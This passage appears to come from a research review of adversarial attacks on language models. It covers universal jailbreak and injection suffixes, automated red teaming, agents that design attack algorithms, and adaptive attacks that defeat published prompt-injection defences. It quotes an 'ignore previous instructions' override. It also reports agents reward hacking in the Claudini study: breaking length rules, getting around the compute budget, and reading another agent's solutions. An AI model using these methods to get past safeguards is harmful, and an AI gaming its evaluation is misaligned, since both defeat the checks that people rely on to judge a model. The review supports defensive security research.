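Individual searches use fewer queries than finding a universal suffix when there are fewer than 25 documents. Above that, each additional document can require as many as 2,000 more queries if searched individually, while the universal suffix needs no further search.

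The break-even point is similar when calculated from actual spending. Most universal searches stopped early, after an average of about 3,700 candidates. That is about 37,000 queries, or 18 full individual searches, but individual searches also stopped when they succeeded. The nine universal searches cost $27, or $3 each, and the 180 individual searches cost $25, or about 14 cents each, so a universal search breaks even at about 22 documents.

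An attacker may care more about the number of successes. Individual searches cost about 43 cents per flip, including the failed searches. A $3 suffix with a 43% success rate reaches the same cost per flip after about 16 documents. If these average rates held for 1,000 documents, individual searches would cost about $139 and flip around 320, while the universal suffix would still cost $3 to find and flip around 430.

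On sports news, the universal suffix flipped 10% of documents and individual searches flipped 30%, so using only the universal suffix would miss most of the weaknesses that individual searches find. A tester who wants good coverage with fewer searches could try the universal suffix first and then run individual searches only on the documents it doesn't flip.

The figure of 25 is specific to these budgets and to one version of one commercial model. More generally, if a universal search averages over m documents and tries B_u candidates, and an individual search uses B_p queries, then

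N* = m × B_u / B_p.

Averaging over more training documents may make the suffix more general, but it also raises N*, the number of inputs the suffix must be used on to make up for the compute spent finding it. When both searches try the same number of candidates, N* equals m, the number of training documents.

### What people contributed

In the FlipJev experiments, nobody wrote a suffix for a particular document, but the search relied on human decisions. People chose the word list and the banned words for each task. They also wrote six seeds, four of them after seeing the forms that earlier searches on emails had converged on. The searches on all nine datasets started from the seed that had worked best on emails, though that seed flipped no documents in them unmodified.

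Universal attacks that people had written in advance did no better. Liu and colleagues tried well-known prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text, such as one telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and answer "no". None changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests on emails, or on any of the other datasets. Jev would have earned a perfect score on this static attack set, but that score would be misleading because nobody adjusted the injections to Jev's answers, and people who did might still be able to attack it.

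Most of the successful suffixes resemble a garbled question about whether the negative answer is correct, and don't give an order. Deleting the word for the negative answer, or shuffling the suffix, stopped it from flipping any documents. When Jev was warned to ignore instructions inside the text, the total number of flipped documents rose from 122 to 155. Liu and colleagues conclude that Jev is reacting to a pattern of words rather than obeying a command, which would explain why the same suffix works on unrelated documents.

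### How universal is a universal suffix?

The word "universal" can mean that a perturbation works on other inputs, other tasks or other models. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others.

The evidence shows perturbations working on many inputs far more often than on all of them. The FlipJev suffixes worked on between 10% and 67% of new documents from their own datasets. The researchers also tested Jev as a judge of logs of AI agents' actions, using one universal suffix for each of two benchmarks. Both suffixes lowered the danger score of all 30 unseen logs, but the drop was large enough to change the verdict on nine logs in one benchmark and only one in the other.

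In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small open chat model, optimizing each on a single request that the model should refuse. They then tested the suffixes on 741 such requests. Most worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Some suffixes were therefore fairly general without any averaging over inputs, though others barely worked beyond the request they were made for.

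Ben-Tov and colleagues' explanation involves attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Just before a chat model replies, it processes a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers measured how much of the information reaching the last of these tokens came from the suffix and how much from the request. GCG suffixes contributed about one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, and the request's share shrank. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens, almost all the previously successful attacks failed.

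Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 in the model layer where the link was strongest. This is moderate, so dominance can't be the only thing that makes a suffix general, but two interventions suggest that it is a cause. Rewarding the suffix search for producing this kind of attention raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, though only from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. Weakening the strongest attention links cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and slightly reduced the models' general performance.

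The usual way to make a GCG suffix general is to minimise the summed loss over several prompts, which multiplies the compute by the number of prompts. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran three trials per model comparing one suffix optimised for ten prompts with ten suffixes optimised for one prompt each, using the same total compute. At least one of the ten separate suffixes beat the joint one in all three trials on Qwen 2.5, in two on Llama 3.1 and in none on Gemma 2. Joint optimisation is therefore not always the better use of compute, although an attacker with ten suffixes must also test them to find the best one.

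Results vary even more across tasks. Liu and colleagues tested each dataset's suffix on the other eight datasets, for 72 combinations. On average, a suffix flipped 18% of the documents. The suffix found on full computer science papers flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, but only 50% in its own. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker could find a suffix with one application and use it against another without first testing it there. But that suffix was the best of nine, so 18% is a better guide to what an attacker could expect from an arbitrary one. The tasks are also similar, since nearly all involve deciding whether a text is about some subject.

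Some of the suffixes failed when the form of the answer changed. Each request to Jev also included the same question as a choice between two named options. On five datasets, the universal suffixes changed none of the 150 answers in that form. The choice format offers no lasting protection, because a new search aimed at it on two of these datasets flipped the answers for 22 of 60 documents.

Transfer between models seems to depend on where the weakness comes from. Wallace and colleagues' inference triggers worked almost perfectly on a model not used in the search, probably because all three models had learned from the same flawed dataset. Their trigger for "where" questions succeeded 46.7% of the time on the model it was made for, but between 5.9% and 9.4% on three others. Using two copies of the original model in the search raised two of those rates, to 30.7% and 14.4%, and slightly lowered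 the third. Song and colleagues' natural triggers, made on an older type of network, lowered BERT's accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones.

GCG suffixes transfer less widely between chat models than early reports suggested. According to Liu and colleagues, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found poor and inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. A universal suffix can therefore save most of the work of attacking another thousand texts, but the attacker may still have to repeat the search for the next model.

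## Can AI systems learn to write attacks or design attack methods?

A universal suffix saves searches because the attacker uses the same text again and again. Another way to save them is to train a model that writes a new attack on request. This approach, amortised generation, has a high initial cost that the attacker spreads over all later attacks. If the training data cost D, the training costs T and each attack costs g to generate, the average cost of N attacks is

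(D + T) / N + g.

Researchers have also begun to give AI agents the job of designing the search algorithm, which until recently only people did.

### One model questions another

Redwood's attempt to train a model that wrote attacks stalled because no program could tell whether a passage described an injury. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) looked for offensive answers, which a program can score, at least roughly. One language model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability r that the answer is offensive. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. This is red teaming in a broader sense than the attacks on film reviews, because the questions don't alter an existing text.

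The simplest version needs no training. The researchers gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. They collected 500,000 different questions, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the answers, or 18,444. Writing a prompt for a new kind of test usually took them a few minutes. Ganguli and colleagues paid people at least $1.50 per attempt, and at that rate 500,000 attempts would have cost at least $750,000, although each attempt they paid for was a whole conversation rather than a single question.

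The team then used the flagged questions to make the question-writer more effective. The strongest method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was −log(1 − r), so an answer with r = 0.5 earned 0.7 and one with r = 0.99 earned 4.6. Left alone, a model trained this way may settle on its single best question. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the training maximised

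(1 − α) × reward − α × distance from the starting model.

With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions led to offensive answers, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model repeatedly produced questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because these worked well. A method with a 40% success rate can therefore reveal fewer separate weaknesses than one with a 3.7% rate. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as difficult as a set that paid people had written for an earlier study. The human-written questions were more often offensive themselves (36%, compared with at most 19% for the trained models), so the two sets probably reveal different weaknesses.

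People didn't write the test questions, but they did write and label the conversations used to train the classifier. The classifier's mistakes also matter more at this scale. If it wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable answers, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 flagged answers would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues suggest having people or other classifiers check the flagged answers if there are many false alarms. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person 51 hours and would not reveal any failures the classifier had missed.

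### Imitating human attackers

Developers often want to train a model on generated attacks to prepare it for later attacks by people. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether learning from past human attacks makes the generated ones more useful. Their main source of human attacks was the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, which contains 16,900 human-written training examples. They trained a BERT classifier on these examples plus generated attacks, then tested it on the human-written examples from the second and third rounds.

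They built two generators on T5, a language model about as good at the task as the classifier, so any improvement would not come from a more capable model's knowledge. Direct imitation (DI) learns to write a statement when given a passage and the intended label. Imitation plus controlled exploration (ICE) adds a very simple classifier that checks the text after each token and steers the generator towards the intended label. ICE mostly recombines phrases from its training examples. In one case it combined a statement about a county's growing population with another about a mountain resort to claim that the resort's population had grown.

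These are the classifier's accuracies on human attacks:

| Generated attacks added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERTAttack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| ICE, imitating ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| DI, imitating human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE, imitating human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

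Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 percentage points. ICE helped much less when it imitated ordinary examples, so most of the benefit came from the human attacks and not just from having more text. The word-swapping attacks made the classifier worse on the first two rounds. All of these accuracies are low. Even the best classifier got about half the answers wrong in the first round and more than half wrong in the later ones, while guessing among the three labels would get two thirds wrong.

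The usual measures of attack quality did not predict which attacks would help in training. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the classifiers at least 94% of the time, more often than those of either imitator. The researchers checked 100 examples from each method and found correct labels on 51% of TextFooler's, 78% of ICE's and 39% of DI's. Yet training on DI's examples improved the classifier, while training on TextFooler's mostly harmed it. Training can apparently tolerate many wrong labels if the classifier still learns something useful from the examples, but a test set with 61% wrong labels would be worthless.

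The paper also tests how many human examples the generator needs. With 1,024, DI raised accuracy to 36.5% in the second round and 36.1% in the third. With 500, it improved accuracy in the third round but did slightly worse than no generated data in the second. At the roughly $1 per example that Nie and colleagues later reported, 1,024 examples would cost about $1,000 and the full set about $17,000. But a developer might not save the difference, because only the generator used fewer examples in this test, and the classifier had already been trained on the full set.

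The results for hate speech are weaker. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. The AUC rose from 0.76 to as much as 0.84 on the round of attacks that the generators had imitated. On the two later rounds, the better generator raised it by only 0.02, which is about one standard error.

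Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the improved classifiers, so nobody knows how quickly human attackers would adapt. Redwood did test this, measuring how much longer its writers took after adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues' added training also reduced accuracy on ordinary inference examples.

### Making the search cover six kinds of failure

A generator that repeats one successful prompt gives a tester little new information. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore require the search to produce varied prompts. Their system looks for six kinds of failure, including gaming a scoring rule, disclosing private data and misusing tools. Starting from seed prompts that people selected, a language model writes new prompts for each category and alters the promising ones.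 An automatic detector scores the target's replies. Despite the phrase "learning-based" in the title, the method evolves the prompts without training the model that writes them.

The search tries to find the set of prompts A with the highest total score, under these limits:

- A contains at most 1,000 prompts.
- A score for the diversity of the prompts is at least 0.7.
- Coverage is at least 0.8.

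Coverage is the share of categories in which at least one prompt gets a score above a set threshold:

C(A) = (1/k) × (number of categories j in which the highest score exceeds τ_j),

where k is the number of categories and τ_j is the threshold for category j. With six categories, a coverage of 0.8 means at least five.

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the system found 47 failures that experts confirmed. Three human experts found 12 with the same number of queries, and AdvPrompter, an existing automated attack, found 23. The comparison with people is unfair because 1,000 prompts are much more work for three people than for a program. The study is a preprint, and its main results come from one model.

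Removing the limits one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Setting | Failures found | Categories covered | Failures per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All limits | 47 | 6 | 4.7 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 | 3.9 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Up to 2,000 prompts | 49 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited prompts | 52 | 6 | 1.1 |

Without the coverage requirement, the system found only three fewer failures, but all of them were in two categories. The total alone does not show this. Another 1,000 prompts turned up only two more failures.

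Wei and colleagues put the cost at about $12.50 per failure, or just under $600 for all 47. That covers computing and access to the models, but not the time experts spent confirming the results.

### Paying for the search once

SALSA learns from attacks that a search has already found. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained it on 1,686 suffixes from Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection. GCG, a gradient-guided search, had optimised these suffixes against three small open models. SALSA is never given the request that a suffix is for, so an attacker can add its output to any request.

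The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a suffix s into a probability distribution over lists of numbers, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the suffix from z, one token at a time. Training maximises

E[log p(s | z)] − β × KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution, q, differs from a standard bell curve, p. After training, the attacker no longer needs the encoder and can generate new suffixes of up to 20 tokens by drawing random numbers from the bell curve and decoding them. Generation is very fast because the networks have only two layers of 128 units each.

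| Method | Generation time per request |
|---|---|
| GCG | 366.85 seconds |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, 100 suffixes | 3.46 seconds |
| SALSA, 100 suffixes | 0.041 seconds |

AmpleGCG-Plus is an earlier trained generator, so the reduction from 3.46 to 0.04 seconds that Rajput and Subramanyam emphasise compares two methods that avoid a new search. SALSA is about 9,000 times faster than GCG.

These times exclude the original search for suffixes. If each of the 1,686 suffixes had taken GCG 367 seconds, finding them all would have taken 172 hours. Spread over 1,000 requests, that adds 619 seconds to each, which is more than running GCG separately every time. Over 100,000 requests, it adds about six seconds. Ignoring training time, SALSA starts to save time overall after about 1,686 requests, the number of suffixes it learned from. The real search probably took less time because the models were smaller,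 and Rajput and Subramanyam didn't have to run it because the suffixes were already public. But they expect new models to require new suffixes and retraining, so someone would have to run another search.

The times also leave out testing the suffixes, which requires the target to answer the request with each of the 100 suffixes and a judge to assess the replies. Beyer and colleagues estimate that a standard GCG run takes as much computation as generating 46,000 replies. If we count the replies but not the judging, SALSA therefore takes about 1/460 as much computation as GCG.

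SALSA needs so many suffixes because most of them fail. The table shows how its success rate against Llama-2-13b-chat changes with the number of suffixes per request. The last column shows what the formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, predicts if every suffix has an independent 5% chance:

| Suffixes tried | Success rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
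| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The match is close, given that the test used only 100 requests. SALSA seems to produce many weak suffixes rather than a few strong ones, and the shortfall at higher numbers of suffixes suggests that some requests are harder to attack than others. With one suffix per request, GCG succeeded on 22% of requests against the same target and SALSA on 5%. SALSA's 96% is not comparable with GCG's 22% because it took more than one suffix per request. GCG also had an advantage, because it had optimised its suffixes on this target, while SALSA had learned from other models.

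Rajput and Subramanyam also give a theoretical reason to expect the generator to work. Its average success rate can differ from that of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of suffixes. The bound is correct but is of little use for new suffixes. The training distribution assigns no probability to anything outside the 1,686 examples, so if 90% of the generator's output is new, the distance is at least 0.9. The distance is small only if the generator mostly copies its training data.

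The newest model in the SALSA study, GPT-4o, came out in 2024, so the results don't show how well SALSA would work against the models of 2026. SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests against GPT-3.5-Turbo but 45% against GPT-4o. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on at most 22% against GPT-4o.

### Letting an agent rewrite the algorithm

People designed both GCG and SALSA. The researchers behind *Claudini* (2026) gave the design work to AI coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent starts with the code and results of 33 published attack methods and repeats this loop:

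1. Read the existing methods and results.
2. Write a new search algorithm as a program.
3. Run the program within a fixed compute budget.
4. Study the result and decide what to try next.

The agent doesn't write the suffixes itself. It writes the program that searches for them.

One of the tasks is harmless. The program has to find 15 tokens, x, that make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens, t₁ to t₁₀. It tries to minimise

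L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Because the target tokens are random, the program can't exploit the way chat models usually begin their replies. Each attack is limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about half the earlier estimate for a standard GCG run on a model with 8 billion parameters. This limit stops the agent from improving its score just by searching for longer.

The researchers compared the agent with Optuna, a conventional program that tunes a method's numerical settings. Optuna ran 100 trials on each of 25 published methods, and its best loss on the model Qwen-2.5-7B was 1.41. The agent beat that with its sixth version and reached 0.12 with its 82nd. The size of these losses suggests they are averages per token. If so, the model gave each target token a typical probability of about 24% with Optuna's best suffixes and 89% with the agent's.

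The tenfold gap applies to one model and to the targets used during development. On new random targets, the average advantage was much smaller:

| Model | I-GCG tuned by Optuna | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 2.51 | 1.85 |

I-GCG, an improved form of GCG, had the lowest average loss of the tuned methods. The agent's method had an average loss 26% lower than that, but it did worse than I-GCG on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had used that model during development. On Gemma-2-2B, the published method ADC reached a loss of 0.27 without any tuning, which was lower than both. The comparison favours the agent because it worked on three of these models, while Optuna tuned the other methods' settings only on Qwen. In separate tests, the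 agents' methods outperformed published ones against a safety classifier and a model trained to resist prompt injection.

Version 82 mostly combines two existing methods. ADC starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each one to a single token, and a technique from I-GCG scales down some of the gradients. The agent then tried 46 variants that differed only in their settings. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. Most of the new ideas were ways to continue a search that had got stuck, such as changing a few tokens at random.

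To find out how much the agents relied on earlier human work, the researchers took away the library and left only GCG. Opus 4.6's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 1.06 to 6.03. The agents could still use the internet, though, and Opus 4.6 found another published attack there. The researchers suspect that their set-up also discouraged invention, because the agent had to run a full attack to test each idea.

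The process needs few resources compared with a research project. GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens in one run and needed about 19 minutes per experiment, or 32 hours for 100 experiments, with five GPUs and a $100 subscription. The resulting algorithm still has to run a new search for every target text, so the process saves design work but doesn't reduce the number of searches.

### Breaking defences in unfamiliar code

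Improving one score by editing well-organised code is easier than breaking somebody else's defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the harder task. Agents receive the description and code of a defence for image classifiers and must write a program that produces adversarial images.

The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a course on testing robustness. The course versions use similar ideas in code rewritten to be easy to analyse. The best agent on the course defences, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of them but only 13% of the defences from papers. A different agent did best on the defences from papers, breaking 21% of them and 54% of the course versions.

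The large gap suggests that results on tidy exercises poorly predict results against real defences. Giving the agents a paper describing a successful attack did not significantly improve their results, so their main difficulty was probably turning an idea into a program that worked with someone else's code. These results are from March 2025, and the agents in *Claudini* are considerably newer, but the two studies measure different skills, so comparing them doesn't show how much agents have improved.

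Building the benchmark took a lot of human effort. The researchers narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable ones, then tried to run the code from each. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours of manual work, often because it depended on outdated software, and only 46 papers remained.

Carlini and colleagues chose their task partly because a program can verify success. Success is much harder to verify for text, because an agent attacking a sentiment classifier would also need a reliable way to check that the altered review was still positive.

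### Seeds, scores and shortcuts

People still supply the seeds that the search starts from. When Wei and colleagues removed the seeds, their system found 28 failures instead of 47 and covered four categories instead of six. With random seeds it found 35. Good seeds help, but they may also steer the search towards weaknesses people already know about. Wei and colleagues classed only 12 of the 47 failures as new patterns.

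Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure, because a program can apply a rule but can't settle which rule the test should use. In one of their cases, the target model invented realistic personal details. They counted this as disclosing private data, on the grounds that plausible false data can mislead people and be misused, but another team might have called it fiction.

Even with a clear rule, the scores need checking, because when failures are rare, most of the replies an accurate detector flags can be acceptable ones. Wei and colleagues' detector was 89% accurate. If 50 of 1,000 replies were real failures and the detector were equally accurate on failures and acceptable replies, it would flag about 45 failures and about 105 acceptable replies, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

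An automatic judge can also count a poor reply as a success. Rajput and Subramanyam asked four researchers to rate the relevance of 40 replies that the judge had accepted, on a scale from 1 to 5. Replies obtained with SALSA averaged 4.6 and those obtained with AmpleGCG-Plus averaged 3.6, although both methods had a 100% success rate on the model used in this comparison. Some of the AmpleGCG-Plus replies barely addressed the request.

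Validity checks matter even more when an agent optimises the score directly. On a sentiment task scored without them, an agent could succeed with an algorithm that simply writes negative reviews. The random-token task in *Claudini* avoids this problem because there is no original meaning to preserve.

The agents in *Claudini* did exploit the scoring in other ways, which researchers call reward hacking. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then began to use suffixes longer than the rules allowed, hunt for lucky random starting points and start each search from the best suffix of the previous one. This last trick got around the compute budget, because each search built on the work of earlier ones. The reported loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the attacks did no better on new requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up and tried to build on the solutions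 of a Claude agent that shared its GPUs. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

The rules allowed GPT-5.5's most effective shortcut. The suffix in the random-token task is longer than the target, so the search can start from a suffix that already contains the target, and the model only has to repeat it. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any agent. Testing on new targets couldn't expose the shortcut because it works on all of them. The researchers told the agent not to use it and left that version out of their main comparison. When they tried that version on prompt injection, it did worse than the published methods that Optuna had tuned.

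## What do human attackers still contribute?

Programs now do much of the searching for attacks, and agents such as those in *Claudini* have begun to design the programs, but developers still pay people to attack their models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds, between late 2025 and August 2026, of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan runs with government institutes and major AI developers. It also mentions a three-week contest, jointly sponsored by several developers, with large prizes. Developers pay for human attacks partly because experts have a record of getting past defences that had stopped automated ones.

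### Twelve defences, attacked again

The fullest evidence comes from October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences for language models. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some aim to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections. They work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimised against known attacks.
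- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that try to recognise an attack.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs the model a second time with a different request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway.

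All the attacks in the study were adaptive and followed the same loop: propose a text, score its effect on the target, and use the best candidates to write new ones. The gradient version was GCG, which the researchers ran only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning version, a language model had five tries per session and saw its score after each, and the researchers updated its weights after a batch of sessions. The search version kept a pool of candidates and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on them, while a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. The fourth version was a competition for human attackers.

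Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case the team tried against StruQ. The test of Data Sentinel used harmless tasks, such as getting a model to detect spam when it had been asked to judge sentiment. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

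For the other defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an AI assistant reads messages and files that may contain injections. They compared AgentDojo's static attack, a fixed template, with up to 800 queries of adaptive search. These are the success rates on two of the four models they tested:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
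|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues emphasise that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, where the search succeeded 99% of the time. The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so its 0% success rates on that model can't be used to judge the defences.

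The search was weaker against GPT-5 Mini than you would expect from the headline figures. Spotlighting lowered its success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to attribute to chance in 80 test cases. The researchers believe the search would break GPT-5 Mini too with a bigger budget, but they didn't test this. Protect AI and PIGuard, the filters that helped most, each reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

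### Why algorithms won on images

Nasr and colleagues attribute the overconfident early results partly to the field's experience with image classifiers. In computer security, inventive people find most new attacks, with software as an aid. Image classifiers were an exception because simple gradient methods broke their defences far more reliably than any person could, so the human part of an adaptive attack was to write and run the code. Researchers who moved on to language models expected the same approach to work again. But the automated attacks they built were slow, expensive and fiddly, and experts routinely did better by creative trial and error.

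Human attackers remain useful partly because gradients are a poorer guide to changing tokens than to changing pixels. People also have an advantage against systems that follow instructions, because they can invent a pretext or a false context, which an attack that only swaps synonyms cannot do.

The argument therefore applies to experts who may write whatever they like, not to every attack on text. In the 2021 film-review comparison, TextFooler flipped about twice as many labels as crowdworkers who could only swap single words.

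### Hundreds of people against one search

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Participants typed an injection into a web page and watched the assistant react. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so people had a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

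Nasr and colleagues say that people defeated every challenge, although three pairings of a model and a defence have a 0.0% success rate per submission. Either successes against those pairings were rarer than one in 2,000, or the claim is about each challenge as a whole and not every model in it.

The researchers compared people with the search on the 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, so people collectively scored 100%, while the search scored 69% (20 scenarios). Three people had attempted all 29. The best of them scored 75% (about 22 scenarios), and the other two scored lower than the search. The best individual therefore led the search by about two scenarios, compared with nine for the group.

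A group's pooled success rate can be high even when most of its members rarely succeed. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. The search ran only once per scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, three runs per scenario would break 97% of the scenarios. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but according to the paper, results varied a lot between runs and restarts should help significantly.

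Query counts don't settle the comparison either. People were more efficient by this measure, and the best needed as few as 50 queries. But if 200 people each send 50, that is 10,000 queries, over twelve times the search's budget. Each attempt also takes a program a few seconds of computing, while a person has to think of something to write. The prizes came to $500 per challenge, which doesn't include the time of everyone who won nothing.

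Averages are misleading in the other direction, since an open contest attracts beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Some of the competition's success rates were higher with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The defence seems unlikely to have made the model so much weaker. Participants may have been more practised or more persistent in one challenge than in the other.

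### Trained agents in 2026

Nasr and colleagues claimed human superiority only as of the time of writing, and that comparison is already dated. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised against various defender models that were also learning. The agent earned a reward when a permitted attack worked, and a defender earned one for resisting and finishing its task. The agent could try an attack, read the result and revise it, much as a person would. The training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

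The researchers took scenarios from the late-2025 round of Gray Swan's competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, with one attempt and no access to the target, roughly matched the average human success rate. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did best, well ahead of people.

The average human success rate is low, however. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants in that round made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. GPT-Red could comfortably beat the average participant and still miss scenarios that the best participants, or the whole group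 together, would break, so OpenAI's result and the 100% in the 2025 study can both be right.

The participants also showed no sign of running out of attacks. Their successes grew roughly in proportion to their attempts on every model, whereas the search in the 2025 study usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. This growth may overstate how many separate weaknesses people found, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

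OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then replayed the competition's human attacks on the new model. None of them worked, though the automatic scoring wrongly counted one as a success. This was a static test, like the ones that made the twelve defences look strong, so it doesn't measure what the same people would achieve if they could adapt to GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model afresh, its success rate was below 4%, but OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's earlier attacks.

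These results weaken the claim that human experts are better attackers, at least for prompt injections in preset scenarios that a program can score. But the evidence comes from one company testing its own agent, and the target model was older than the attacker. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss. The tests couldn't measure that ability because their scenarios were already set up.

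### Expert hours as a measure of robustness

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for a wide range of requests the model should refuse. If every system fails, researchers can't use the success rate to tell which is hardest to break, but they can still compare how long an expert needs to break each one.

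In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of the first and over seven hours for the second:

(7 × 60) / 10 = 42,

which the institute rounds to 40. Redwood's writers had taken 2.2 times as long after adversarial training. Redwood averaged over many examples and gave a confidence interval, though, while the institute's figure compares one pair of tests.

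Much of the 40-fold rise depends on what attackers already knew. Breaking the first system took ten minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it, while the second required a new attack. The ratio therefore compares looking up an attack with inventing one. The rise might have been far smaller if the first developer had blocked that one known attack, and it could shrink once someone publishes the new method.

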